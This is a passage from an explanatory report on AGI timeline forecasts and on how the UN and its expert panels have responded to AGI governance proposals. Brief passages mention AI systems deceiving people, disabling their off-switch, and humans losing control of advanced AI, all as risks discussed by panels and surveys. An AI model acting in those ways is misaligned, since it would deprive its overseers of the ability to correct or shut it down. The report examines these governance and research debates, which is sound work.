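Moving the panel's 2050 date earlier to account for recent surprises also risks correcting the same mistake twice. The panellists gave that date in spring 2026, after the olympiad result and the higher score on LiveCodeBench Pro, so they may already have adjusted for both. A further adjustment for the same reason would go too far unless the panel had reacted too little. It may have, because a new model came close to the experts' end-of-2026 forecast for METR's software tasks before the survey closed.

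Test scores can also look more surprising than the progress behind them. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steadily rising trend, a score can go from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who expects a gain of two points instead of ten will be far off on the score but perhaps only a year or so off on the date, which is the error that matters for AGI.

The strongest reason to keep the later dates is that tests leave out much of the work covered by the Institute's definition of AGI. A system could do very well on mathematics and programming problems, which have clear answers, and still be unreliable at work that takes months and depends on colleagues. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, which was more than the panel expected but still a small share.

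Tests of AI's own forecasting ability show how hard results can be to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. One superforecaster wrote that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system now ranked above superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that some superforecasters had expected an early AI win for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill, such as the design of the test. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but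 the argument could still be right.

Readers also can't simply adopt the long-term views of whoever has been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The most accurate participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest. Short-term accuracy might be more closely related to forecasts of AGI dates, which are more like the questions about AI progress, but the tournament's risk estimates don't test this.

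Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which comes closer to a direct test. Superforecasters put it at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081. The experts would therefore gain much more on the superforecasters if he does than they would lose if he doesn't. The result will also depend on what Bostrom is prepared to call AGI.

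## What have governments and the United Nations done with the panels' advice?

The Millennium Project's network took its AGI proposals to the United Nations through a panel of nine experts, but none of the panel's main recommendations appears to have become policy by late November 2026. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but it decided to create both before the nine experts first met.

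### How the AGI panel came about

In September 2024, an open letter asked the President of the UN General Assembly to convene a special session on AGI. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* links the request to a recent international study, apparently the Millennium Project's Delphi, and reports that the study rated a multi-stakeholder system most likely to work. That system did rank first, but only about half of those who rated it expected it to be highly effective.

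A few weeks later, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project spoke in Seoul to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, who have no vote there, and despite its name it is not a UN organ. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on David Wood's blog dw2, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, though the Lords vote on laws.

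The Council decided in Seoul to form a group that would write a statement on AGI. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024) that this statement would lead to a special session and that he had been asked to help shape it. He then chaired the panel, which met online from January 2025. The panel took a draft to the Council's April meeting in Bratislava and released its report on 28 May.

The panel's main conclusion, its recommendation of a special session, was already in its instructions from the Council (UNCPGA). These appear in an appendix to the report, published in Spanish as *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (UNCPGA, 2025). The Council told the members to stress the urgency of the issue and described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. The members may well have agreed, but their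 recommendation wasn't an independent finding.

### What the nine members recommended

All nine members thought AGI might well arrive within this decade, though they acknowledged that experts disagree about the date. They wanted the special session to consider four proposals.

| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Global AGI observatory | Track progress towards AGI and give governments early warnings |
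| International certification system | Check that an AGI follows human values, doesn't deceive people and was developed securely |
| UN framework convention on AGI | Set risk levels and red lines, with stricter international action for riskier systems |
| Feasibility study | Find out whether a UN agency for AGI could work |

In the English text that Wood quoted, the paragraph on certification duplicates a general passage about urgency from earlier in the report. The Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), has the same mistake, but the Spanish edition has the correct text. Readers of the faulty versions would have learned little more about the certification system than its name.

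The members didn't cite any of the Delphi's ratings, though Glenn's biography lists the study. The four proposals don't include the Delphi's top-rated requirement, a ban on AGIs disabling their off-switch. The Delphi seems to have influenced the panel mostly through the people who had worked on the study.

Several members had such ties. Glenn led the Millennium Project, and Mariana Todorova chaired its Bulgarian Node and wrote one of its AGI scenarios. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the 55 people in the study's first phase. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, José Jaime Villalobos leads its work on multilateral governance, and Russell also grades AI companies for it. The other three members were Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee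 on AI governance.

At least six of the nine already had links to one of two organisations that want stronger AGI governance. These links don't show that anyone was biased, and Xue and Kwak brought experience of governments that many AI panels lack.

### Why unanimity isn't a survey result

If only 30% of AI experts thought AGI might well arrive within this decade, the chance that nine experts picked at random would all think so would be 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Even if 80% thought so, the chance would be only 13%. Unanimity in a random group of nine would therefore be good evidence that the view is very common among experts.

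An organiser who instead looked for nine people already concerned about AGI could get the same result whatever the other experts thought. The former presidents' panel was closer to this case, because its terms of reference called for five to eight international experts on AGI but didn't set out how to choose them.

The phrase "might well" also makes the statement easier to agree with, since someone who gives AGI a 20% chance this decade could sign it, as could someone who gives it 90%. A survey would have recorded that difference. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's much larger panel, using a demanding definition of AGI, gave answers that imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

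The nine used a definition that is easier to meet, under which AGI matches or exceeds human intelligence across a range of cognitive tasks. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides for the Council, calls this "early AGI" and notes that some people think it already exists, so people could disagree about whether the panel's forecast has already come true. He thinks "mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code, could take another two to five years.

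Other UN expert groups have handled disagreement differently. The UN AI Advisory Body called its 2024 report a "majority consensus" and didn't expect every member to endorse every point. The UN's newer scientific panel looked for findings that all 40 of its members could accept. Maria Ressa, one of its two chairs, said this pushed the text towards the centre, according to the UN's transcript of a briefing. Agreement on the scientific panel is better evidence than agreement among the nine, because its members came from 37 countries and from fields including medicine, economics and philosophy. But seeking findings that everyone could accept also makes the text cautious, since any strongly held objection can keep a finding out.

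### What the General Assembly did

Governments acted on the Advisory Body's advice to create a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create both as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, set out the details.

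The Assembly had made the basic decision to create a scientific panel four months before the AGI panel started work, and the AGI panel itself described the coming scientific panel as a product of the Compact. The AGI panel's report came out three months before the resolution and might have influenced its details, but the resolution doesn't mention AGI.

The new bodies have little power. The scientific panel writes one summary report a year, which has to be relevant to policy without recommending any. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, although the Advisory Body wanted it held twice a year. According to the UN's FAQ, the dialogue can't regulate anything. Both bodies have to leave out military AI, so they can't take up one of the AGI panel's main worries, that swarms of autonomous weapons controlled by an AGI could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

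The selection process was far more open than the AGI panel's. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the UN, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

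The scientific panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after about a month and a half of writing. Ressa summed it up in three points: AI's progress is speeding up, power over it is becoming more concentrated, and nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems. The evidence included a test of 2,500 very hard questions, on which the best AI score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

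At the briefing, a journalist asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio, the other chair, replied that making recommendations wasn't the panel's job, and that it would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the AGI panel must rely on governments, not the scientific panel, to endorse an observatory or a convention.

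### A working group, a treaty and a special session

Glenn's side also made a more modest request, that the scientific panel have a working group on AGI. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes a dinner in New York at which the Council discussed this with the Assembly's new President, Annalena Baerbock. It would have been fairly easy to arrange, because the resolution lets the panel set up its own working groups. Bengio's election as co-chair in March 2026 also gave a member of the AGI panel a leading role on the scientific panel.

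Glenn's slides of May 2026 quote Bengio as regretting that the scientific panel still had no AGI working group, although one group was studying misalignment and related safety problems. According to the quotation, most members worried much more about current harms, inequality, human rights and the environment, and both ordinary academics and members with industry ties resisted considering more hypothetical dangers. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. In July, however, control was one of Ressa's three main points at the public briefing.

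In the same slides, Glenn mentions a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, which Villalobos is leading at the Future of Life Institute. Villalobos was one of the nine who recommended a framework convention, so the draft directly continues the panel's work. But Glenn lists it among items for discussion and names no government that supports it. A treaty drafted by a campaigning organisation could save diplomats time, but it has no legal force unless states negotiate and ratify it.

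The same list included a special session, which member states were to request. An open letter issued through the Club of Rome, a think tank, also called for one (Fucsko, *A Necessary Precaution*, 2026). Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) argued for an emergency session and for making AGI the scientific panel's main focus. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the Assembly had agreed to hold a special session.

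Political agreement had also become harder. At the General Assembly in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. US President Donald Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the Security Council, China argued for restrictions and close cooperation, while the United States opposed global governance, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

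Governments then split over a resolution supporting the scientific panel and the dialogue. On 24 November, an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December (72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026)). CNews reports that Western countries objected especially to its passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies, so a vote against it wasn't necessarily a vote against the panel. Under the UN Charter, a special session of the Assembly needs a request from either the Security Council or a majority of UN members. A Council request needs nine of its 15 votes, and no country can veto it. A majority is 97 of the 193 members, so the 79 countries that voted for the Russian draft wouldn't be enough.

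### How claims changed on the way

Some of the panels' claims changed from one document to the next. The nine experts wrote that AGI might well arrive "within this decade". A few weeks later, *Future of AGI* (Glenn, 2025) changed this to "within 5 Years". The two phrases meant nearly the same thing in June 2025, but anyone who reads the second in 2027 will take it to mean by 2032.

Press coverage also made the panel seem more official than it was. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens by attributing the warning to the United Nations. The warning came from nine experts working for a council of former officials, and the UN's member states had not agreed to any of it.

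In his slides of 2025 and 2026, Glenn says that half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance "that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI", and credits a survey by the "Center for Human Technology". The figure isn't in the panel's report. He repeated it, with the same credit, in an article for the Club of Rome, *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

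AI Impacts carried out the survey in 2022. The name on the slides is probably a mistake for the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders quoted AI Impacts' result in an almost identical sentence in a widely viewed 2023 talk.

That year, AI Impacts asked a random group of its 738 respondents how likely they thought it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer from the 162 who replied was 10%, so at least 81 of them gave 10% or more.

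The "half" and the "10%" are therefore right, but the slide leaves out disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. Some respondents may have thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and their answers don't show what they would have said about extinction alone.

The choice of question is a bigger problem than the small number of answers. AI Impacts chose the group at random, so the standard error on a share of one half is only about four percentage points. Another random group answered a question about AI advances causing the same outcomes in any way, and its median was 5%, compared with 10% for the question about losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of those ways, so the broader question should have received the higher answer. Quoting only the 10% leaves out a lower result that is inconsistent with it.

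In May 2026, Glenn could have made nearly the same point to the former presidents, with the right source and a more recent date, by citing AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey. Up to about half of the researchers in that survey gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance.
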